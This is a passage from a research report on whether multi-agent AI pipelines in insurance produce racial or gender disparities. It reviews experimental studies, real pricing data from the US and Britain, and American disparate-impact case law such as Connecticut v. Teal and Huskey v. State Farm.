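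On average, the men's summaries contained about 5% more physical-health terms, a smaller effect than these examples suggest. Rickman did not test whether the summaries would have changed anyone's care. The results show that the problem can occur, but they are weak evidence about current models because Llama 3 and this version of Gemma date from 2024.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) did test a later decision. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of artificial résumés that carried names from eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that judged how well the candidate suited the job. The summaries almost never included the candidate's name. A second model then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 in a hiring simulation.

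The table shows how often the same résumé passed under one name and failed under the other, with a pass mark of 6. Gemma wrote the summaries.

| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini as scorer | Gemma as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Only the sentence of judgement | 8.8% | 10.2% |

When the scorer read the résumés, some groups consistently did better than others. When it read only the one-sentence judgement, the differences between groups were negligible, but individual results became less stable. Scoring from the judgement alone would have passed a component test that compared group averages, even though changing a candidate's name could turn a pass into a fail.

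In 72–88% of the cases where changing the name substantially altered the tone of the judgement, running the model again with the *same* name did so too, so much of this instability was not specific to names. Such arbitrary decisions violate individual fairness, but they are not proxy discrimination if they affect all groups alike. The experiment also doesn't test a pipeline blind to race and gender, because the summarising model saw the names.

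### Three models that debate each case

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that groups of agents can behave differently from their members. The researchers built 20 systems, each made up of three different models. Twelve systems predicted whether American adults earned more than $50,000, and eight predicted the credit risk of German bank customers. In one debate format, the agents saw each other's answers from the start. In the other, each agent wrote a draft alone and then revised it after reading the others' drafts. Debate ended when all three agreed or after five rounds.

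The researchers highlighted three of the income systems. Here, the gap is the difference in accuracy between predictions for men and for women.

| Members of the system | Members' gaps when working alone | Gaps after debate, in the two formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
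| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

The first system had a larger gap than any of its members, the second had a smaller one, and the third matched or came close to its best member. In the median comparison between a system and one of its members, debate reduced the accuracy gap by 3% for income and 8% for credit. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. Madigan and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict a system's bias from its members' biases.

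The income results come from only 488 people, so that conclusion is less secure. If about two-thirds were men, each gap in the table has a standard error of roughly 0.035. The first system's gap exceeds its worst member's by at most 0.021. Some of the error cancels because the system and its members judged the same people. But if debate changed whether the answer was correct for just 5% of them, the change in the gap would still have a standard error of about 0.02. Chance could easily produce a rise of that size, especially in a system picked from twelve as an example.

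The largest reported increases are also less alarming than they sound. The paper states that debate amplified bias by up to a factor of ten in extreme cases. That figure appears to come from the third system and a different measure, the gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). Grok 4's gap was 0.023 and the system's was 0.256, about eleven times as large. The multiple is large mainly because Grok 4's gap was close to zero. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 0.277 on its own, so the system was still less biased on this measure than one of its members.

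The choice of measure can reverse the result. In the first system, the members had equal-opportunity gaps between 0.069 and 0.151. After debate, the gap was 0.003 in one format and 0.147 in the other. These figures are very imprecise because few women in the dataset earn more than $50,000, but they still show that a system with a larger accuracy gap is not necessarily worse for qualified women.

If the published example prompt is typical, none of the income systems avoids protected attributes. The prompt describes the person as a "57-year old Male" and gives his relationship to the head of the household as "Husband", which would still reveal his sex if "Male" were deleted. The study therefore offers some evidence that debate can change the gap between groups, but none about what happens when sex is withheld from every agent. The composition theorems give firmer support for its advice to test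 the whole system.

### Bias introduced on purpose

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted a bias and measured how it spread. Their agents predicted which students would fail a course. In the simplest of three pipelines, a single agent made the prediction. The second added an agent that first explained patterns in the data. The third also included a conventional statistical model and a judge. It used the statistical model's result if the prediction agent agreed with it, and otherwise the judge decided.

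The researchers secretly instructed one or more agents to favour one sex. They measured the effect by adding the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. For example, if the rate fell from 30% to 20% for women and rose from 30% to 35% for men, the effect would be 0.15.

The paper's abstract reports that bias in the whole system can exceed the sum of the agents' separate biases. The results for the largest pipeline, with instructions to favour women, are more mixed.

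| Model used for all agents | Sum of the three separate effects | Effect with all three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

The joint effect exceeded the sum for two of the five models, but only Gemini 3's excess was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. In a second dataset, Gemini 3's joint effect was 0.140 against a sum of 0.113, a difference that could be due to chance. The first dataset's test set had only about 79 students, about 40 of each sex, so one changed prediction in a single run would move the measure by 0.025.

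Still, a plausible explanation for Gemini 3's result is that a biased agent can do more harm when the agent that checks it shares the bias. Suppose the statistical model predicts failure for a group of women, and the prediction agent normally disputes 5% of those predictions. The judge sides with the agent in a quarter of the disputes, so 1.25% of the predictions change. If only the prediction agent is biased, and disputes 30%, then 7.5% change. If only the judge is biased, and sides with the agent 90% of the time, 4.5% change. If both are biased, 27% change. That is an increase of 25.75 percentage points, whereas the two separate increases add up to only 9.5.

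The same design protects against a single biased agent. When only the prediction agent had the biased instruction, the effect in the largest pipeline was on average 74% smaller than in the version without the statistical model and judge. An insurer could get similar protection from a conventional model that reviews an agent's decisions, as long as that model is not itself biased.

The experiment cannot show how bias arises among compliant agents, because the researchers supplied the bias themselves. Even in the runs without biased instructions, the prompts drew every agent's attention to the students' sex.

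### Equal hiring rates with unequal scrutiny

Testing only final decisions can miss unequal treatment along the way. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated hiring by two committees. A technical lead, a peer and a recruiter screened the candidates, and three executives decided on those who passed. In each run, all six agents used the same model. The researchers kept the candidates' qualifications fixed and varied details such as names, national identity, university, home city, hobbies and career gaps. They recorded more than 311,000 cases across three models.

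Final hiring rates were often fairly balanced, but the agents treated candidates less evenly before the decision. In their private assessments, they flagged career gaps as suspicious, and they requested more investigation of some identity groups than others. In some committee designs, details such as a candidate's university or hobbies influenced judgements of ability. On the researchers' scale, signs of unfairness were 2.7 to 4.7 times stronger in the process than in the outcomes. That ratio depends on how they put very different measures on one scale, so the specific examples are more informative.

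The agents in this experiment only asked for investigations, and nobody carried them out. In a claims pipeline, a similar request could delay payment by weeks, so an insurer should count it as an outcome for the customer. The problem also seems partly fixable. When the researchers gave the agents rules, such as requiring evidence relevant to the job before treating a career gap as a risk, the study's overall measure of unfairness fell by 72.3%, while the hiring rate changed by only 1.86 percentage points.

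### Agents that make the same mistakes

A second agent is a weak safeguard if it makes the same errors as the first. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often agents are wrong about the same forecasting questions. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for agents built on the same model and 0.40 for agents built on different models. If n agents have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

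n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. Ten agents on one model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones, and ten on different models about 2.2. A market of ten agents on the same model was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent.

Buying agents from different vendors may not do much to stop them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. In a separate test on résumés, the effect of sharing a company was not statistically significant.

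*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, though some of that may be because the models had seen the answers to certain questions in training. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions more generally that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. If some questions are hard for all models, even unrelated models will tend to fail on the same ones.

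The effect on a pipeline depends on how the insurer combines the agents. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims from group A and 15% from group B, and the insurer adds a second agent with the same error rates.

| Valid claims wrongly refused | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| A claim must pass both agents | A: 9.75%, B: 27.75% | A: 5%, B: 15% |
| The second agent reviews refusals | A: 0.25%, B: 2.25% | A: 5%, B: 15% |

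When agents make the same errors, repeated checks do less harm, but having one agent review another's refusals is useless. An insurer therefore has good reason to use a different model, or a person, to handle appeals against an agent's decisions.

The same problem can extend beyond one company. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and independent. A household that applies to many home insurers could similarly be turned down by all of them. These studies did not test whether shared errors fall more heavily on particular racial groups.

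### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have removed a protected attribute from every agent in an insurance pipeline and then compared final outcomes across groups, though a limited search may have missed one. The closest studies each lack an essential part of this design.

| Study | Decision-makers | Was the attribute hidden from every agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | One model | Yes, but clues remained |
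| Nghiem and colleagues | Two models in sequence | No, the first saw names |
| Madigan and colleagues | Three models in debate | No, the example prompt states sex |
| Wu and colleagues | Up to three agents and a statistical model | No, the prompts refer to sex |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two committees of three agents | No, some versions varied names |

Results from agents that are given a person's race or sex may not carry over to agents that aren't. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the same scenarios with and without information on race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers shifted by an average of 3.85 logits (units of log-odds), enough to turn a 50% chance of a given answer into about 98%.

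Building a suitable pipeline is feasible. *Governing the Edge* (2026) describes a prototype that underwrites commercial property and vehicle insurance with several agents. It has ten compliance rules, which the designers wrote into the transitions between agents. A version for household claims could support an experiment along these lines:

1. Researchers collect real claims, including the claimants' own accounts, for which later investigation has established whether each claim was valid. A third party keeps the records of race and sex.
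2. They remove race and sex from every agent's inputs, including names, pronouns and words such as "husband". They also check each handoff, in case an agent has put the information back.
3. They test each agent on the cases that actually reach it, and continue only if every agent passes a standard set in advance.
4. They run each claim through the whole pipeline several times, and compare payments, delays and investigations across groups.
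5. They give the same files to a single agent that makes the whole decision.

The last step would compare the pipeline with the single agent. If both produced the same gap, proxies in the files would be the likely cause, and dividing the work would have added nothing. If only the pipeline produced a gap, the cause would be the division of work or the handoffs. Repeating the experiment with all agents on one model, and then on different models, would show whether errors shared between agents affect the gap.

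The experiment needs real claimants from each group, not just matched files with different names. Changing the name on a file tests whether an agent reacts to names, but it can't show whether members of one group more often lack receipts or live in a particular postcode. The experiment also needs many more cases than most existing multi-agent studies used. Researchers would need about 1,700 valid claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between payment rates of 80% and 76% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 6,500 from each group to detect a difference between 80% and 78%.

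## Data from insurance and other systems in use

Insurers hold records on far more customers than any experiment would need, but outside researchers usually see only quoted prices or average claims by district. Studies of real prices must therefore estimate how much each customer is expected to cost the insurer, and most disputes about these studies concern that estimate.

### Car insurance prices in four American states

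The best-known American study is ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, published with the magazine Consumer Reports in April 2017. The journalists asked every state for claims data by ZIP code (the American postcode), but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied any. For each ZIP code, they divided insurers' payouts on liability cover, which pays for harm a driver does to others, by the number of insured cars. They then compared quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record and excellent credit, between mostly minority ZIP codes and other ZIP codes with similar payouts per car.

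In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged the same driver at least about 10% more in minority ZIP codes, according to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*. In the other three states, gaps appeared only in the riskiest areas, where 9 of 18 insurers in Texas and 8 of 21 in California charged over 10% more. In Chicago, insurers paid out $172 per car each year in East Garfield Park, which is mostly minority, and $216 in Lake View, which is mostly white. But Geico quoted the same driver $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

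James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, objected that the study compared the losses of all drivers in an area with the price for one driver. Lynch (2017), in *Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, illustrated this with annual mileage. To adapt his example, suppose losses average $200 per car in two ZIP codes. In one, people drive 10,000 miles a year. In the other, they drive only 5,000, but each mile costs the insurer twice as much because the roads are more dangerous. Someone who drives 10,000 miles would cost $200 to insure in the first ZIP code and $400 in the second. An insurer that charged those amounts would be charging exactly what each driver costs, but ProPublica's method would show a disparity of 100%.

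In a statement carried by Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017), the journalists replied that they had found consistent results for more than 40 other driver profiles. This doesn't answer the objection, since any profile with the same mileage in both places would show the same false gap. But the objection explains the results only if drivers in minority areas tend to drive less, or more safely, on more dangerous roads, and Lynch gave no data showing that they do.

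ProPublica had a better answer to another criticism, that an individual insurer's losses may differ from the industry average. Nationwide had disclosed its own losses in a California filing. When ProPublica used those losses instead of the state's figures, it found that Nationwide's subsidiary Allied charged 21% more in risky minority areas, rather than 14% more. This comparison covers only one insurer in one state.

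A later industry comparison, *Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021), gave state legislators what appear to be loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. The figures were 66.0% for minority neighbourhoods and 62.6% for others in Missouri, 70.2% and 66.0% in Texas, 55.0% and 53.8% in Chicago, and 57.2% and 58.5% in the rest of Illinois. If they are loss ratios, minority neighbourhoods got slightly more back for each dollar of premium in every area except Illinois outside Chicago.

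Loss ratios avoid the mismatch between one driver and all drivers. However, a market-wide average can hide insurers that overcharge, and equal loss ratios don't rule out proxy discrimination, as the old-roof example illustrates.

Regulators in California and Illinois also criticised ProPublica's method, but California's insurance department opened an investigation into the pricing gap. In *California Department of Insurance Review of Class Plan Filings for Disparate Pricing* (September 2017), Consumers Union thanked the department for investigating.

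### The "ethnicity penalty" in Britain

In 2022 the British charity Citizens Advice published two estimates that people often confuse. The first, based on 18,000 car insurance costs reported by people who had come to the charity for help with debt, was that people of colour paid about £250 a year more than white people. The second, the better-known figure of £280, comes from a test with imaginary customers. According to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, researchers requested 649 quotes for six personas in eight postcodes, keeping most details, such as car and job, the same. Quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where more than half of the residents came from ethnic minorities.

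Eight postcodes are too few to separate ethnicity from everything else that differs between places. According to *Ethnicity penalty adds £280 to car insurance costs*, the charity also acknowledged that everyone in the expensive postcodes pays the higher price, whatever their ethnicity. The test is therefore evidence of a possible disparate impact, but not of insurers treating neighbours differently.

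The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, published a much larger study in December 2025, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies from 2019 to early 2024. They had no data on customers' ethnicity, so they used the ethnic make-up of each customer's local area, typically 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They estimated how premiums varied with the area's minority share after allowing for the customer's age, the type of policy, whether the area was urban and, above all, the insurer's own estimate of what claims would cost.

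Those adjustments removed most of the gap. In Luton, where the minority share was 43% and the average premium was £627, they reduced the difference from almost £300 to £28. In Ipswich, where the minority share was 6%, a difference of £4 remained. Barakov and colleagues suggest that running costs, or risks missing from the insurers' estimates, might explain the rest.

The result is good evidence that insurers in this sample did not add much to their own cost estimates in minority areas. It is weaker evidence about proxies, because a proxy may already have influenced those estimates. In the old-roof example, the same method would show no unexplained difference. Barakov and colleagues did not investigate why expected costs differ between areas.

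Actual claims would partly check the insurers' estimates. The researchers tried to use them in the main analysis, but 53% of the values were missing or zero. A simpler comparison of averages gave little sign that insurers overestimated costs in minority areas. The gap between expected and actual claims was roughly constant, except in the tenth of areas with the highest minority shares, where it was slightly larger.

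In a July 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up* (2026), Citizens Advice accepted the main finding that risk pricing largely explained the differences. It was disappointed that nobody had followed up with help for people who face high prices.

### Washington's comparison of premiums and losses

The DC Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (2024) collected data on individual policies from 23 car insurers for 2019 to 2021. Insurers don't record race, so the department's consultants inferred it from each customer's name and address. They focused on policies with one car and one driver.

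Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year and white drivers $705, a gap of $326. Adjusting for age, driving record, payment method and the car's age reduced the gap to $295. After further adjustments, including marital status, coverage limits and past lapses in coverage, the gap was still $271.

For 237,595 of the policies, the department could also compare premiums with losses, as its *Report on Market Conduct Examination* sets out.

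| Inferred race | Average premium | Average loss | Losses as a share of premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 60% |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 43% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 38% |
| White | $710 | $256 | 36% |

Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers, but their losses were 2.38 times as high. By the cost-based standard, these averages do not suggest that insurers overcharged Black drivers as a group. NAMIC (2024), a trade association of mutual insurers, argued that the study's method was flawed and did not support a finding of unfair discrimination.

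However, the averages don't show whether insurers discriminated by proxy. More than 80% of drivers in every racial group made no claim. A careful Black driver could pay too much because of a factor that tracks race, even if Black drivers as a group paid less relative to their losses. The department suspected credit scores and homeowner discounts, but it hadn't collected data on either, and it also lacked the value of each car. The remaining $271 is therefore a gap that the available data couldn't explain, not an estimate of discrimination. Territory, an obvious proxy, played no direct part because Washington doesn't let car insurers use it to set prices.

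The department had previously examined specific insurers' models and found no factors that would directly introduce bias, but it could not determine from that review whether the models had unintentional bias. The new study therefore used final premiums to measure the combined effect of all the rating factors. None of the insurers described any effort to check whether a factor correlated with race before using it.

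In the data, quotes from human insurance agents were lower than quotes from other sales channels, and Black consumers were less likely to get quotes from agents. The department recommended finding out why. If the same person would get a lower price from an agent, some of the gap could come from how customers are routed, before any pricing model runs. If agents instead attract customers who cost less to insure, the channel may not affect the price.

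### Thin evidence on claims

Much less public evidence exists on how insurers treat claims, because document requests, delays and refusals stay in insurers' files. The Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law at New York University commissioned a survey of about 800 State Farm home insurance customers in the Midwest. Black customers were 39% more likely than white customers to report having to submit extra paperwork. The survey relies on customers' accounts and can't show which step in the claims process led to the requests. The survey is part of the background to a lawsuit. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026), the lawsuit blames State Farm's algorithmic tools for racial disparities in claims processing.

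The lack of claims data also weakens the studies of prices, most of which measure risk by what insurers paid out. Suppose true losses in a minority district average $200 per car, but the insurer wrongly refuses a fifth of the claims by value, so recorded losses average $160. A researcher would then compare the district's premiums with those of places where true losses average $160, and might report an overcharge when the problem was the refused claims.

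### Two handoffs outside underwriting

Researchers can sometimes find where a disparity begins if they can see what one step passes to the next. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied about 43,500 white and 6,100 Black patients at a large American teaching hospital. A commercial model used insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost. The hospital used these predictions to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help with complex illnesses. It automatically identified patients whose predicted costs were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

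Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the model would have passed a component test of how accurately it predicted cost. But the Black patients were sicker, with about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients at the threshold for automatic identification. The health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, partly because they had poorer access to care. A low predicted cost could therefore mean either good health or too little treatment, but the hospital treated it as a sign of good health.

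When the researchers simulated a programme without this gap in health, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the model's manufacturer to make it predict a combination of cost and health instead of cost alone, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. An insurer could make a similar mistake after a storm if it sent adjusters first to the claims with the highest predicted payouts. Poorer households with cheaper belongings would wait longer, even if they had lost everything they owned.

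*Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) reports a real case of the competition that Dwork and Ilvento described in theory. Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook advertisement for science and technology careers in 191 countries. They set it to reach men and women alike, but it reached over 20% more men than women.

Women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it, which counts against the explanation that the system had learned women were less interested. The pattern also did not follow differences in women's position between countries. The most likely cause was that other advertisers will pay more to reach women, especially younger women, so a system set up to get the most views for its money showed the advertisement to more men. Lambrecht and Tucker inferred this from advertising prices and did not observe the rival bids in each auction. Still, their study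 shows how a neutral instruction can produce unequal results because of what unrelated firms do. An insurer that advertises a discount online could have the same problem before anyone applies for a policy.

### How many insurers use AI and test it

Targeted online advertising is the most common marketing use of AI among American insurers, according to Cole and colleagues, who compare four surveys the NAIC has run since 2021. Each percentage below is the share of responding insurers that used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it.

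| Type of insurance | Survey year | Insurers responding | Any use | Claims | Fraud detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 80% | 58% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | Not given | Not given |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 92% | 54% | 65% |

These figures include plans and experiments, so they overstate actual use. For example, 84% of health insurers were already applying AI, according to NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. The lines of insurance are also hard to compare because the life and health surveys counted generalised linear models, a standard statistical technique in insurance, as AI, but the car and home surveys did not. The car survey is five years old and predates ChatGPT.

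Only the health survey covered testing in any detail. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that 63 of 84 health insurers (75%) tested their algorithms' outcomes for bias, and 59 (70%) tested the data used for modelling. Only 32 (38%) used statistical methods to infer protected traits. Some of the others may have recorded data on race, or may test only for traits they already know, such as age and sex. No comparable figures exist for car, home or life insurers, which generally know less about their customers' race.

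A "yes" in the survey could also mean component tests or end-to-end tests. The distinction matters because many insurers combine models from different sources. Cole and colleagues found that car and home insurers mostly used their own models to assign and approve claims, but outside firms' models to calculate settlements. At about 16% of home insurers and 12% of health insurers, contracts for outside data or models also limited what regulators could see.

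### Finding the step that causes a gap

A study of final prices can detect a gap without identifying its cause. In Washington, a credit score, a homeowner's discount or the sales channel could each have produced part of the $271 gap. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause of the gap they studied because they had the score the model passed to the hospital and separate records of patients' health.

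In conventional pricing, an insurer sets premiums by a fixed plan, so a regulator with the plan and the customer's details can recalculate a premium, change one factor and see the effect. Language-model agents can give different answers between runs, so an investigator would need a record of what each agent received and passed on.

No public study appears to have measured outcomes by race or sex in a deployed multi-agent insurance pipeline. The studies of prices and health care concern conventional models, and Allianz's published figures for Nemo cover speed. It is therefore unknown whether multi-agent pipelines widen or narrow the gaps in existing systems.

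## Court cases about decisions made in several steps

A customer who suspects that a pipeline has discriminated usually sees only the result, such as a late payment or a refusal. To win in court, she may have to identify the step responsible. American judges have disagreed about this requirement since the 1980s, mostly in employment cases. Those cases don't govern insurance, which has its own state standards, but judges draw on them in housing cases, and federal housing law covers some home insurance.

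### The order of proof

A disparate impact claim has three stages. Lawyers call the sequence burden-shifting because the duty to prove something passes from one side to the other. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal employment statute, the stages are:

1. The claimant proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
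3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a similar sequence for housing claims in 2013. At the second stage, the defendant must prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.

If the "practice" being challenged is an insurer's fraud check, the insurer has to justify only that check, and the claimant has to propose a better one. If the practice is the whole pipeline, the insurer has to justify the pipeline as a whole, and the claimant could propose a change anywhere in it, including a different order of steps.

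### A fair total with an unfair step

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court considered a promotion process in which one step harmed Black candidates but the final result favoured them. Connecticut considered candidates for promotion to supervisor in its welfare department only if they passed a written test. Four Black employees who had already served as provisional supervisors failed the test and sued. About a month before the trial, the state made its promotions.

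| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Connecticut argued that the "bottom line" excused the test because Black candidates had a higher promotion rate overall. The Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other Black candidates did not help those the test had excluded. Justice Powell replied in dissent that when a claim is based on group statistics, courts should consider the result for the whole group.

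*Teal* doesn't decide the reverse case, a pipeline of compliant agents in which each step looks fair but the overall result does not. An insurer could even use Brennan's reasoning to argue that nobody has lost an opportunity if every barrier treats the groups equally. A claimant would answer that the barriers together kept her from being paid.

The claimant could sometimes avoid that argument by challenging each check separately. In the earlier example, three checks each pass 90% of group A's claims and 81% of group B's, which satisfies the four-fifths rule of thumb. But with 1,000 claims from each group, chance would almost never produce a gap of nine percentage points, so each check is still open to challenge. Her case is harder if each step treats the groups equally and the disparity comes from how the insurer combines the steps.

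### The duty to name a practice

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made it harder to bring cases about decisions made in several steps. At salmon canneries in Alaska, non-white workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the cannery lines, and white workers held most of the better-paid jobs elsewhere in the business. The cannery workers blamed this imbalance on several practices, including nepotism, separate hiring channels and a lack of objective criteria. The Supreme Court held that they had to show that each practice they challenged had a significantly disparate impact, and that the racial imbalance alone was not enough.

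The majority did not consider this too heavy a burden for claimants, partly because claimants could obtain the employer's records and federal guidelines required many employers to record the effects of their selection methods. Its rule therefore relied on someone having kept records of the separate steps.

Congress partly reversed *Wards Cove* in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The decision had made claimants carry the burden of persuasion on business justification, and the Act returned that burden to the employer. The Act kept the claimant's duty to identify each practice, except that a court may treat a decision-making process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis".

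An official memorandum on the Act allowed courts to analyse "functionally integrated" requirements as one practice. Its example was the height and weight minimums for prison guards in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Anyone could test each minimum separately, but Alabama used both to measure strength. Together they would have excluded about 41% of American women and under 1% of men.

The exception applies to employment claims under Title VII. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that *Wards Cove* still governs age discrimination claims, because Congress had not amended the age statute in the same way. The housing statute has no such exception either, although HUD accepted in the commentary on its 2013 rule that a claimant might challenge a process as a whole if its elements could not be separated.

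### Whether full logs make a pipeline separable

No court appears to have decided whether a chain of AI agents is separable. If an insurer logs every handoff, an expert can calculate each agent's results by group for the cases that reached it, and can rerun the cases with one agent changed. A judge would probably consider most such pipelines separable, so under the employment rule the claimant would have to name the faulty step.

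But even with a complete log, an expert can't always divide the blame. In the earlier two-flag example, a rule sends claims to fraud review if two agents' flags differ. It refers 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Suppose the expert replaces the document agent's flag with a fixed "yes". The rule then refers everyone whose intake flag is "no", which is half of each group, and the 60-point gap disappears. Replacing the intake flag instead has the same effect. Each agent therefore accounts for the whole gap, although neither produces a gap by itself. This is closer to the memorandum's idea of functional integration than to a series of separate tests.

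The claimant may not need the exception here, because she can name the rule that compares the flags. If a language model reads all the handoffs and makes the decision, she can name that model's decision, which comes close to challenging every step before it. The exception is more likely to apply to a debate in which several agents revise their answers after reading one another's, because each answer would depend on the others, even though the log would record every message.

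Poor logging could help or hurt the insurer. Under the employment rule it should usually hurt, because missing records make it easier for the claimant to show that the elements of the process can't be separated, and the employer then has to justify the entire process. The 1991 Act also excuses an employer from justifying any specific practice that it can show did not cause the impact, which is hard to show without records. Outside employment, missing records may instead leave the claimant unable to prove causation. An insurer that relied on this would still risk regulators asking for the same records. Federal courts can also penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, though the most severe penalties require intent to deprive the other side of the evidence.

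### Causation in housing cases

*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) confirmed, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. The case concerned tax credits for low-income housing. The department had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas where under 10% of residents were white, and for 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. A charity argued that this concentrated Black tenants in segregated neighbourhoods.

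Justice Kennedy's majority opinion also set limits. A claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the claimant can identify a policy that caused the disparity, and a "robust causality requirement" protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. In 2016 the trial court dismissed the charity's claim because the charity had challenged the department's general use of discretion without identifying a specific practice that caused the disparity.

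An insurer could make a similar argument about agents that choose their own steps. If a customer challenges "the use of AI agents", the insurer could answer that this is no more specific than "the use of discretion". The argument is weaker here, because the insurer chooses the models, prompts and routing rules and applies them to every case, which makes them look more like a policy than the separate judgements of many officials do.

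### *Huskey v. State Farm*

The American case closest to an insurance pipeline concerns home insurance claims in the Midwest. Jacqueline Huskey sued State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States, in December 2022, and Riian Wynn joined the case in March 2023. Both are Black. In March 2022 a storm tore the roof membrane off four attached townhouses, including Wynn's and that of a white neighbour who also had a State Farm policy, and the two filed claims the same day. Huskey and Wynn (2023) allege in *First Amended Class Action Complaint* that State Farm took about three months longer with Wynn's claim than with the neighbour's, required more documents and inspections, and covered less of the damage.

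The plaintiffs blame a chain of software. They allege that State Farm keeps claims in an electronic file and that an outside firm's program searches the text for signs of fraud. They say tools such as those sold by Salesforce and Duck Creek then sort claims into "no touch", "low touch" and "high touch" and assign tasks to staff. According to the plaintiffs, staff treat flagged customers with more suspicion. The plaintiffs infer much of this from the companies' public statements.

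The complaint also relies on the survey of State Farm customers mentioned earlier, in which the polling firm YouGov questioned 648 white and 151 Black homeowners in 2021. The ratios below are calculated from the survey's percentages.

| Reported experience | White | Black | Ratio | Probability by chance, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid within a month | 39% | 30% | 0.77 | Under 5% |
| No request for extra documents | 54% | 36% | 0.67 | Under 1% |
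| One to three contacts with staff | 51% | 42% | 0.82 | Under 10% |

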